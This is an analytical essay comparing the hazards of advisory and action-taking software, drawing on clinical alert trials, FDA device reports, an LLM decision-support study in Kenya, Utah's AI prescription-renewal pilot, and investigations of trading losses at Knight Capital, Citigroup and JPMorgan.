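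Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference (P = 0.003), and the death rate without the alert matched those hospitals' rate two years earlier. But the difference came from one of many comparisons, and the researchers grouped the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Adjusting for differences between the patients lowered the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58. Wilson and colleagues call the finding hypothesis generating, which seems right.

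Later evidence makes it unlikely that alerts for acute kidney injury are dangerous in general. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found a relative risk of death with alerts of 0.96 (confidence interval 0.89 to 1.03). Patients with alerts were 16% more likely to get dialysis, although Chen and colleagues rate the certainty of that result as very low. Results also seem to depend on study design. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (2024) notes that seven of ten earlier non-randomised trials reported better outcomes, while the randomised trials found less benefit and occasional signs of harm.

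If the extra deaths were real, they fit neither kind of hazard. Laboratory errors had wrongly indicated kidney injury in only 11 of the 6,030 patients, so the alert rarely gave clinicians wrong information, and the software did not treat anyone itself. A failure table that listed only false and missing alerts would have left out correct alerts that lead to worse care.

### Alerts that lose their effect

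People also get used to alerts. In the warfarin trial, the share of desired responses was highest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end. Clinicians could not simply click this alert away, so soft warnings may well lose their effect faster. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, review evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat, and that doctors respond less to computer prompts over a series of colonoscopies.

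Wilson and colleagues found no sign that the effect of their kidney alert changed over time. This is weak evidence against habituation, because the alert had no overall effect that could have faded. The design also limited repetition somewhat, since the alert did not reappear to a clinician for 48 hours after that clinician had agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis.

Habituation can change *c* even when the doctor and the design stay the same. In the approval version of the dosing assistant, the doctor probably reads the first order of the day more carefully than the fortieth. A catch rate measured in a short trial could therefore be too high for a system that has been running for a year. Repetition also matters outside hospitals, as with the 711 alerts in Citigroup's mistaken trade and the requests that people approve for AI agents.

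### Written cases and planted errors

Experimenters plant errors because real ones are usually too rare to study in a short experiment. The radiologists got wrong suggestions for 12 of 40 mammograms. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. People who see errors this often may become suspicious and start checking. A doctor whose assistant has been right 500 times in a row has less reason to check, so *c* could be lower on a real ward than in these experiments.

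It could also be higher. Participants may take less care with a written case because no patient could suffer. They also cannot examine anyone, ask a colleague or change their minds the next morning when the patient gets worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the mammogram figures directly to practice. The two distortions work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either well enough to correct for it.

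Research on real patients is still scarce. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 review that found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies of language models in medicine. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. Researchers in Kenya have traced harmful advice into the records of real patients. The warfarin and kidney trials involved real patients, but neither tested how clinicians respond to wrong advice.

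None of these experiments tested the same system both as an adviser and with its output taking effect directly. A hospital needs that comparison before it lets a dosing assistant place orders. It could get much of the same information by running the advisory version first and recording every recommended dose beside the dose the doctor finally ordered. Pharmacists could then judge both doses without knowing which was which. This would give the hospital its own values for *e*, *c* and *r*, from real patients and with errors at their natural rate, although rare and dangerous errors might take months to appear.

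## What records from clinical systems show

A hospital's own trial may be too short to reveal a rare and dangerous error, but a national database of accident reports might reveal it eventually. US device makers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they suspect that a product contributed to a death or injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could have. Hospitals have reporting duties too, and anyone else may file a report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

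### 266 reports about machine-learning devices

Researchers searched MAUDE for devices that use machine learning and found 266 reports from January 2015 to October 2021, covering 25 devices. As cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 16% of the reports described actual harm, 9% consequences for the delivery of care, and 4% near misses. Most of the others described hazards that had not hurt anyone.

The researchers attributed 93% of the events to the device and 7% to how people used it. Harm occurred in 10 of the 18 use problems and 33 of the 248 device problems, so use problems were 4.2 times as likely to cause harm (confidence interval 2.5 to 7). The true difference is probably smaller, because harmless use problems are likely to be missing from the 18. A manufacturer has to report a malfunction that could have hurt someone, even if it didn't, but a nurse who misreads a screen without consequences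 has little reason to tell the FDA.

Problems with data input account for 82% of the events, but most differ from the problem with the dosing assistant's weight field. In 203 of these 218 events, the device captured no data at all, usually because of a mechanical fault, and only 15 involved faulty data. One model of mammography machine accounts for 184 of the 266 reports (69%), so the 82% mostly reflects breakdowns of that one product.

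The 43 harms are more informative about how people got hurt. The table groups them by route. (The grouping is not the researchers' own, and a few cases could go in a different row.)

| Route to harm | Harms | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of function | 22 | Scans stopped or produced unusable images, so patients had extra X-rays |
| Wrong or misunderstood information | 14 | Radiation, surgical screws or biopsy markers went to the wrong place; patients got too much radiation; staff missed a heart-valve fault; insulin software contributed to two cases; consumers relied on heart and fertility apps |
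| Physical action | 7 | Machinery struck patients or moved during a biopsy; one patient felt an electric shock; one X-ray exposure did not stop |

Both reported deaths are in the information row, though neither is clearly the software's fault. In one, a user had replaced the manufacturer's ultrasound settings with ones that hid a leaking heart valve, and nobody knows how much the delay in treatment contributed to the death. The other comes from an anonymous complaint about insulin software, and the manufacturer could not confirm the complaint.

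The seven physical actions seem to have been machinery faults, such as a scanner arm moving without a command, rather than cases of a model acting on a wrong conclusion. At the time, most machine-learning devices that recommended a diagnosis or treatment needed a clinician's approval, so the reports contain very little evidence about action hazards.

Clinical records show that approval can fail. A radiotherapy planner working from home on a small laptop screen moved the target area with an accidental click. Colleagues reviewed and approved the plan without noticing, and the machine delivered the first treatment to the wrong place.

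Correct information can also mislead people. Five consumers got a reading of "normal sinus rhythm" from a home heart monitor while having a heart attack, and one of them delayed seeking care. The readings may well have been accurate, because the device detects irregular rhythms and a heart attack can occur without one. The manufacturer attributed these events to user error, although the misunderstanding was easy to foresee.

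None of these figures gives a rate of harm, because nobody recorded how often people used the devices. The 11 near misses include insulin and radiation overdoses that users caught in time. Comparing the near misses with the 14 harms in the information row wouldn't reliably show how often people catch errors, because people who catch an error usually correct it without reporting it.

### Two studies of recalls

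Recalls avoid part of this problem, because researchers at least know how many devices are on the market. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. Manufacturers had recalled 40 of them a total of 113 times, including 27 recalls of one device. Software problems accounted for 75% of the recalls and included wrong doses, flipped images and scans sent to multiple patients.

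In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them, half within about 15 months of approval. Ren and colleagues conclude that problems with use most often triggered recalls, which seems to contradict the first study because the two teams measured different things. Lin and colleagues classified the stated reason for each recall, while Ren and colleagues examined whether devices with a certain kind of reported problem were more likely to be recalled for any reason.

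Even on that measure, use problems differ little from output problems. Manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported use problem (39%) and 10 of the 26 with a reported output problem (38%). Ren and colleagues estimate that a use problem roughly triples the hazard of recall, but the interval runs from 0.97 to 10.71, so the data are compatible with no effect.

Ren and colleagues found a clearer difference between device types. Recalls affected 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware and 2.1% of standalone software. This is weak evidence that acting is more dangerous than advising, because many of the combined devices are scanners that only take pictures, and hardware adds parts that can break. Neither team sorted devices by whether they advise or act.

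### From a language model's advice to the patient

Researchers in Kenya studied AI advice directly, rather than working backwards from something going wrong, as accident reports do. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, added a button to its electronic records that sent a patient's notes to GPT-4o and returned suggestions. Most of Penda's staff are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe after a three-year diploma. Staff used the tool in 36,670 consultations between July and September 2024.

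Physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). They found harmful advice in 115 (7.8%) and rated 37 of these cases as major concerns and 78 as minor. The clinician appeared to have adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, so 67 harmful recommendations (58%) reached the final notes, close to the invented 60% in the ISO 14971 example.

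The tool also made some plans safer. The physicians had found a safety concern in 547 of the clinicians' initial notes, and the model's advice removed the risk fully in 67 of these and partly in 51. The paper's abstract describes all 118 as fully mitigated, but its results do not. The advice reduced the risk in only 22% of the notes with a safety concern, while clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice.

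If the clinics had carried out every recommendation automatically, there would have been 115 harmful actions instead of 67. But this could also have reduced the risk in up to 480 consultations instead of 118, because in 362 consultations the clinician kept to a risky plan despite helpful guidance from the model. The comparison is rough because it ignores how serious each risk was, and some of the advice called for tests or drugs that the clinics did not have. It shows that people who check a model's advice can reject good advice as well as bad, as the radiologists did in the mammogram experiment.

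The model did not necessarily cause a bad decision in each of the 67 cases where its recommendation appeared in the final notes. A clinician may have already chosen the treatment but not yet typed it when the advice appeared. When Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the major concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. That treatment would have been in the final notes without any advice. The study had no comparison group to show what clinicians would have done alone, and in 13 consultations they introduced a new risk on their own. The notes also record what clinicians planned, not whether patients were injured. Follow-up reviews found that none of the harmful advice had led to an adverse outcome.

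A randomised trial can deal with most of these problems. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at the same clinics to work with or without a later version of the tool. This version checked the notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Failure included emergency care, missed diagnoses and return visits for unresolved symptoms.

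After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the result reversed to favour the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77. The confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial shows neither a benefit nor a harm. The reversal probably occurred because clinics contributed patients unevenly to the two groups, with the largest supplying 1,088 to one and 401 to the other. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect. Six patients died and 27 went to hospital, but independent reviewers linked none of these events to the tool.

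The physicians who reviewed 2,000 of the trial's consultations found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of clinicians who had the tool, but the better plans did not lead to a measurable improvement in patients' health. Similarly, a harmful plan in the earlier notes did not prove that a patient was injured.

Reviewers checked 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice unsafe or inappropriate in only 42, but they considered the clinician's response justified in only 284. The tool seems to have fallen short of its potential mostly because clinicians did not fully follow good advice. But the trial compared advice with no advice, so it cannot show what would have happened if the software had acted by itself.

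### Insulin as advice and as action

Insulin dosing comes closer to that comparison because both designs are in everyday use. A dose calculator uses a person's glucose reading and planned meal to display a dose, which the person or a nurse then gives. An automated delivery system reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts an insulin pump by itself, although most still rely on the user to enter meals.

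Five of the 266 MAUDE reports concerned dose calculators. In one, the software correctly recommended insulin and carbohydrate together, but the user gave only the insulin, and the patient's blood sugar fell too low. A machine that controlled only the insulin could produce the same result if the patient skipped a meal.

The best-known trial of automated insulin delivery is *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown and colleagues, 2019), with 168 participants. People in the comparison group also wore a glucose sensor and a pump but managed their own insulin. The share of time spent in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with automated delivery and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar, but one person with automated delivery developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin.

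In this case, handing the action to a machine improved the result. The machine keeps adjusting the insulin while its user sleeps, in small changes whose effects show up in the next readings. The dosing assistant would order 770 mg at once, with no feedback from the patient until later. But the advantage depends on the sensor. If it reads too high, the pump will give too much insulin, and the same sensor's readings will then lead it to give more.

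Two recalls of insulin systems involved faults outside the dosing algorithm. In 2023 Insulet corrected a phone app for its Omnipod 5 pump because the dose calculator ignored a decimal point typed as the first character. A user who entered .5 units could get 5 units if they didn't notice the error before confirming. The following year Tandem recalled a version of its phone app that kept restarting and drained the battery of the connected pump, which could then shut down and stop delivering insulin. Tandem had received 224 reports of injury by mid-April 2024. The first fault resembles the dosing assistant's pounds-and-kilograms error. The second is a loss of function, which matters more once a person depends on the machine to act.

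### Where regulators draw the line

Regulators distinguish software that informs from software that treats, but their categories do not quite match the distinction between advice and action. In 2014 the IMDRF, the international forum of device regulators, published a scheme that assigns software to risk categories, with IV the highest, based on the patient's condition and how the software's information is meant to be used.

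| Patient's condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive clinical management | Inform clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

If the dosing assistant placed the order instead of displaying a dose, it would probably move from the middle column to the left one, which would raise its category. But software that only gives a doctor a diagnosis to act on is also in the left column. The scheme therefore gives some kinds of advice the same rating as action, as the categories in MIL-STD-882E do.

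The FDA must first decide whether software is a medical device. A 2016 US law exempts decision-support software from device regulation if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information about a patient or about medicine in general, and its recommendations must go to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify, and neither does an assistant that places its own orders, because it gives the doctor nothing to review beforehand.

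In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on this exemption. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This could help an advisory dosing assistant, because it displays one number. The exemption depends on whether a doctor can check the advice, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that many doctors who can check it will not. A regulator could therefore exempt a system whose advice doctors accept almost automatically. In Kenya, the regulator decided that Penda's tool was outside its remit.

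### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot that moves AI from advice to action by having software from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. The state temporarily waived some of its own rules to allow this. Federal law also does not allow AI to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

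The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure for renewing a prescription with Doctronic's software. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription network, and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in health. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a doctor. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 191 drugs are permitted, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. The pilot's intended use is therefore narrow enough to make an ISO 14971 analysis possible.

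The human check changes in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What a doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Reviews every renewal soon after the software issues it |
| Three | Later patients | Reviews a random sample |

The patient numbers for Phase Two come from Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company. Phase One is an approval step, although press reports often describe the pilot as autonomous. In Phase Two the software becomes an executing system, and the doctor reviews its log afterward, like the nurse with the morning log. The log is more useful here than with an infusion pump, because a patient takes a renewed drug over weeks and a doctor can phone to stop it. The pharmacist also still provides a check before the patient gets the drug. Doctronic must label its renewals as coming from an AI, and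 pharmacists can refer any of them to a doctor.

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Their main clinical argument was that every renewal requires a new decision, with a doctor checking for side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Without this review, they argued, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

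The state refused the next day. Officials argued in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already operating safely because a doctor reviewed every decision. That answers the board's concern only for Phase One. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected similarly in May that human review would become episodic as the pilot advanced.

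Another dispute concerns how much patient information the software has. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not recent blood tests, blood pressure or a new diagnosis of kidney disease. In a May 2026 memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) acknowledged that the missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats. It still recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their full health records or see a doctor by video. The office argued that many patients have no regular doctor, and that pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew prescriptions with equally little information.

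The comparison with existing practice is fair, but two of the memo's other arguments are weaker. The office relied on a doctor's review of every renewal in Phase One, a safeguard that the later phases remove. The office also said that the list already excluded drugs needing routine laboratory tests, but in the same memo it proposed blood tests for patients on several listed drugs, including the blood thinner apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list.

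### What the agreement rates measure

People discussing the pilot quote several rates of agreement between Doctronic's software and doctors, but the rates measure different things. The highest, 99.2%, comes from Doctronic's proposal to the state and is the share of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the software's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the consultations. None of them was a prescription renewal.

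According to TechTarget, the state's own figures for the first five months of the pilot show that clinicians who reviewed the software's recommendations to renew agreed with most of them. The agreement rate covers only cases where the software recommended renewal, not the difficult ones it passed to a doctor.

A high agreement rate would still not show that the renewals were right, because a doctor who approves a wrong renewal also counts as agreeing. Suppose, using invented figures, that doctors reject 2% of recommended renewals, catching 40% of the wrong ones and never rejecting a correct one. Then 5% of the recommendations are wrong, including 3% that doctors approve, and removing the approval step would raise wrong renewals from 3% to 5%. If doctors instead catch nearly all the wrong ones, the same 2% rejection rate means the step prevents almost all errors. The state needs to know which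 case is closer to the truth before it moves to Phase Two.

The safety record is reassuring but short. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious incidents, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. An outside test had found possible weaknesses to deliberate misuse, and the office had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Even if none of the 250 patients in Phase One came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1.2%, by the rule of three, a standard statistical estimate for events not yet observed. A doctor also approved every renewal for those patients, so their outcomes are weaker evidence of the software's safety on its own.

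Utah has since expanded the experiment. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported on 5 October that the new pilots range from prescription renewals to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. On 9 October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reported that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on. Doctronic's original agreement runs for 12 months from signing, which Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* dates to October 2025, three months before the announcement. The first term would therefore have ended in October 2026 unless the state extended it.

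The outside evaluators could measure what the agreement rates leave out by having doctors judge a sample of renewals before seeing the software's recommendations, as in the blind comparison suggested for the dosing assistant. Comparing the software's error rate with the errors that the Phase One reviewers missed would show how much protection the approval step had provided.

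## What investigations of trading losses found

Clinical records contain few cases of software acting on its own, but financial markets have had many, because firms have let trading software send orders without human approval for decades. After some of the largest losses, regulators obtained the firms' logs, emails and written procedures and published what had happened, sometimes minute by minute. Their findings show which controls worked and how long people had to step in.

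### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. Its SMARS router program split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges until the customer's order was complete. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm, traces the failure back nine years.

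In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg used a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the router and did not retest Power Peg. If activated after that, Power Peg would have sent orders without stopping. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and Knight had no rule requiring a second technician to check.

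On 1 August, the eighth server received customer orders with that setting and started Power Peg. In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion of short positions. It lost more than $460 million on them.

Knight's best chance to prevent the loss came before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, a Knight system sent a group of staff 97 emails citing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. An FMEA team could easily have counted the emails as a means of detection, even though nobody had the job of acting on them.

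Once trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed the limit in about a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to the router, so passing it did not stop the trading. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

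Knight's technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. Presumably they blamed the new code because it had gone into use that day, and they removed it from the seven servers where it worked. This let incoming orders activate Power Peg on those servers too. The intervention made the losses worse because the technicians had the wrong explanation and no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router.

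The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control on the router's output, such as comparing the orders leaving it with those entering it. Another part of Knight's system had already recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not send this information to the router. A check on the installation could also have prevented the accident, but only an output check would have caught the router sending too many orders regardless of the cause.

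Knight had reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they met the rules. Staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October, a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million, and Knight fixed only the system involved. When the SEC (2013) announced the settlement, one of its officials advised brokers to consider how each component could malfunction and what would then limit the harm, which is more or less a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Few teams would have predicted the combination of old code, a moved counter and a missed server, but an FMEA row for "router keeps sending orders after the customer's order is complete" would have been enough to show that nothing stopped it.

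### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader in Citigroup's London business wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader made the first mistake by typing 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. The system processed this as 58 million units of a share index, each worth about $7,700, and created sell orders worth $444 billion in 349 stocks.

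The trader checked the value, but looked at a field that was wrong. That field normally showed the quantity multiplied by the index price. The price data were missing that morning, so the system multiplied by −1 instead and displayed minus 58 million, which looked right. Other fields on the screen showed the true value. The trader believed the wrong figure and clicked "Execute", so this was a misinformation hazard inside a system that could act.

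A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and chose to override them. The soft warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because of the missing price data.

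The table follows the $444 billion through the bank's systems.

| Control | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First pop-up | Soft warnings | Trader overrode them all |
| Limits on single orders | Hard blocks | Stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Final confirmation, showing about $196 billion | Approval step | Trader clicked "OK" |
| Checks on entry to the trading algorithm | Automatic rejection | Stopped 7 orders worth $7 billion |
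| Limits during selling | Automatic suspension | Paused 242 orders worth $163 billion |
| Alerts to monitoring staff | Information | Nobody contacted the trader in time |
| Trader's own check of the desk's position | Human check | Trader cancelled the order after $1.4 billion of sales |

The automatic controls stopped or paused most of the basket, while the warnings and the confirmation stopped none of it. The length of the list in the first pop-up may explain why its warnings failed. However, the confirmation showed a single total more than 3,000 times the intended sale, and the trader still approved it. Habit may have played a part, as it does with clinical alerts. After a smaller incident on a Citigroup desk in November 2020, a trader said the pop-up appeared frequently because of data and price-limit issues. Internal reviews that year also found that managers were not monitoring traders'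 overrides of soft warnings.

The automatic controls also had serious gaps. The algorithm rejected the $7 billion only because some data were missing and some markets were closed for a holiday. The hard blocks applied to each stock separately, so they removed the largest orders and let through the other 291, a basket that nobody had asked for. A limit on the total value would have stopped all of the orders. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and London got one, set at $4 billion, 11 days after the accident. When markets became volatile in March 2020, the bank had also loosened a control that suspends selling when a share's price moves too far, raising the threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new setting until after the accident.

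A limit on the total would also block a genuine $5 billion sale. That seems easier to accept than the delays in the warfarin trial, because a desk can usually split a large sale or ask for an exception. However, a delay can be expensive if prices are moving.

The trader had time to cancel because the algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the day. In just under 14 minutes it sold $1.4 billion, less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. This design was meant for trading large amounts rather than for safety, but it probably limited the loss more than any warning did. European share indices still fell sharply for a few minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

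The trader discovered the error at 09:07 on a separate system that measured the desk's actual position. It showed a rapidly growing negative position of $800 million instead of the expected positive one of $1.075 billion. Neither of the two monitoring teams intervened in time. One was covering for absent colleagues and escalated none of the 284 alerts about unusually large orders, while its staff called other desks and checked the news to find out why the market had fallen. The other team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The human check that worked depended on one person looking at information that the faulty price field had not affected.

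### A selling program that worked as intended

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% in under five minutes and then recovered most of the loss within about 15. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published a joint report on the crash that September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report at length.

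At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Normally this rule protects the market, because the program sells quickly only when many others are trading.

The rule failed because heavy trading does not always mean many willing buyers. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon passed them on. According to the joint report, in one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The program counted all this as volume. During the crash, trading volume per minute was nearly eight times higher than earlier in the day, so a fixed 9% share would have meant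 selling nearly eight times as fast while prices were falling.

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and waiting buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover. Trading in individual shares stayed chaotic for longer. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and shares in the consulting company Accenture briefly sold for one cent.

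As with the rental cars on the ferries, an FMEA would probably have missed the problem, whereas an analyst using STPA would have had to consider when selling 9% of recent volume is dangerous. The program also did not use the price, the one piece of feedback that would have indicated that it should slow down. A limit on order size would not have helped either if the individual orders were small. The exchange could see the whole market for the contract, and its pause took effect faster than anyone could have decided to impose one.

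Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by buying or selling the last contracts at each price ahead of slower traders. The joint report relied partly on an early version of their analysis, so its agreement with them about the trigger is not independent confirmation.

In 2015 the US government charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, with contributing to the 2010 flash crash through spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. If the charge was right, deliberate misinformation aimed at software as well as people helped cause the crash.

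Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested this using every order in the futures market, timed to the millisecond. They found a large build-up of sell orders in the hour before the crash, but at prices far from the current one, where such orders had little or no effect on later prices. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash and find that the joint report's explanation fits the data. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud later that year, but his plea did not establish what caused the crash.

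Aldrich and colleagues also noticed that reports of trades in a large share fund began arriving increasingly late at almost the same moment as the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label these trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Old prices that looked current may have frightened traders into withdrawing, in which case the labels, along with the five-second pause, could have helped end the crash. But the frantic trading may instead have caused the delay. Aldrich and colleagues call these observations "preliminary and tenuous", and the crash cannot be repeated to test them. They are still a reason not to treat the crash purely as an action hazard, since programs and people may both have been acting on wrong information.

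### JPMorgan's faulty risk model

JPMorgan's loss of more than $6 billion in 2012 happened much more slowly. It came from a unit that traded credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. One of the unit's traders was called the "London Whale" because his positions were so large.

One of the bank's main measures of the unit's risk was value at risk, an estimate of how much the unit could lose on a bad day. In January 2012 the unit exceeded its limit on this measure. At the end of the month the bank introduced a new model that roughly halved the estimate and brought the unit back under the limit. The bank's own task force reported in 2013 that the model ran on spreadsheets and that staff copied data between them by hand. One formula was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their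 sum, which made market swings look half as large as they were. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 4.8% instead of 9.5%.

In early 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office adopted a new model that underestimated the risk of its credit derivatives portfolio. The model did not make trades, so its wrong estimate was a misinformation hazard. According to a US Senate subcommittee's 2013 report, the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. JPMorgan went back to the old model in May, which nearly doubled the office's reported average value-at-risk (an estimate of potential daily losses) for the first quarter, from $67 million to $129 million.

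People had more than three months to find this error, compared with 45 minutes at Knight, yet the loss was over ten times as large. The model was only partly to blame, because managers had plenty of other warnings. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the unit's risk limits in four months. But the case is good evidence that time to intervene is of limited use if the people in charge have a reason to accept the wrong number. It also shows that misinformation can cost as much as a runaway program when the decisions based on it are large enough.

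### Incidents that stay out of public view

These four cases are weak evidence of how often controls fail, because regulators investigate large losses and disrupted markets. As in the clinical reports, errors that people caught in time are mostly missing, so soft warnings may work much better than they did at Citigroup. Hard blocks may also work better than they did in these cases, since they presumably stop many errors completely before anyone outside the firm hears of them.

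The Prudential Regulation Authority's investigation of Citigroup covered four years and revealed incidents that would normally stay hidden. In 2018 the bank bought 2 million shares without making the matching sale and lost $2.7 million. In May 2021 its software sent more than a million orders for a single stock, at about 600 a second. Staff had asked to remove a check that duplicated another, and a bug also switched off the control against repeated orders. An exchange noticed the problem, and Citigroup's staff cancelled the order 18 minutes later. The fault closely resembled Knight's, but it was described publicly only because Citigroup made a larger mistake the following year.

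The official findings on Knight and Citigroup also come from settlements. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, and Citigroup did not dispute the FCA's. The times and order counts are probably reliable, since they presumably come from system records. Statements that a particular control would have prevented the loss are less certain because no court tested them.

### Rules for model outputs and rules for orders

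US regulators have one set of rules for numbers that inform decisions, which includes guidance on model risk, and another for orders that go to market. The 2011 version of the guidance was already in effect when JPMorgan introduced its faulty model. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on 17 April 2026. The regulators define model risk as possible financial harm from models, which "may result from decisions made based on model output". They recommend that independent experts challenge a model's assumptions and that banks compare its estimates with what later happens. Either practice would have been a good way to find JPMorgan's error.

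The guidance would have had very little effect on Knight's router, because it applies to models that use statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates and excludes software that simply follows fixed rules. It is also not enforceable. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices.

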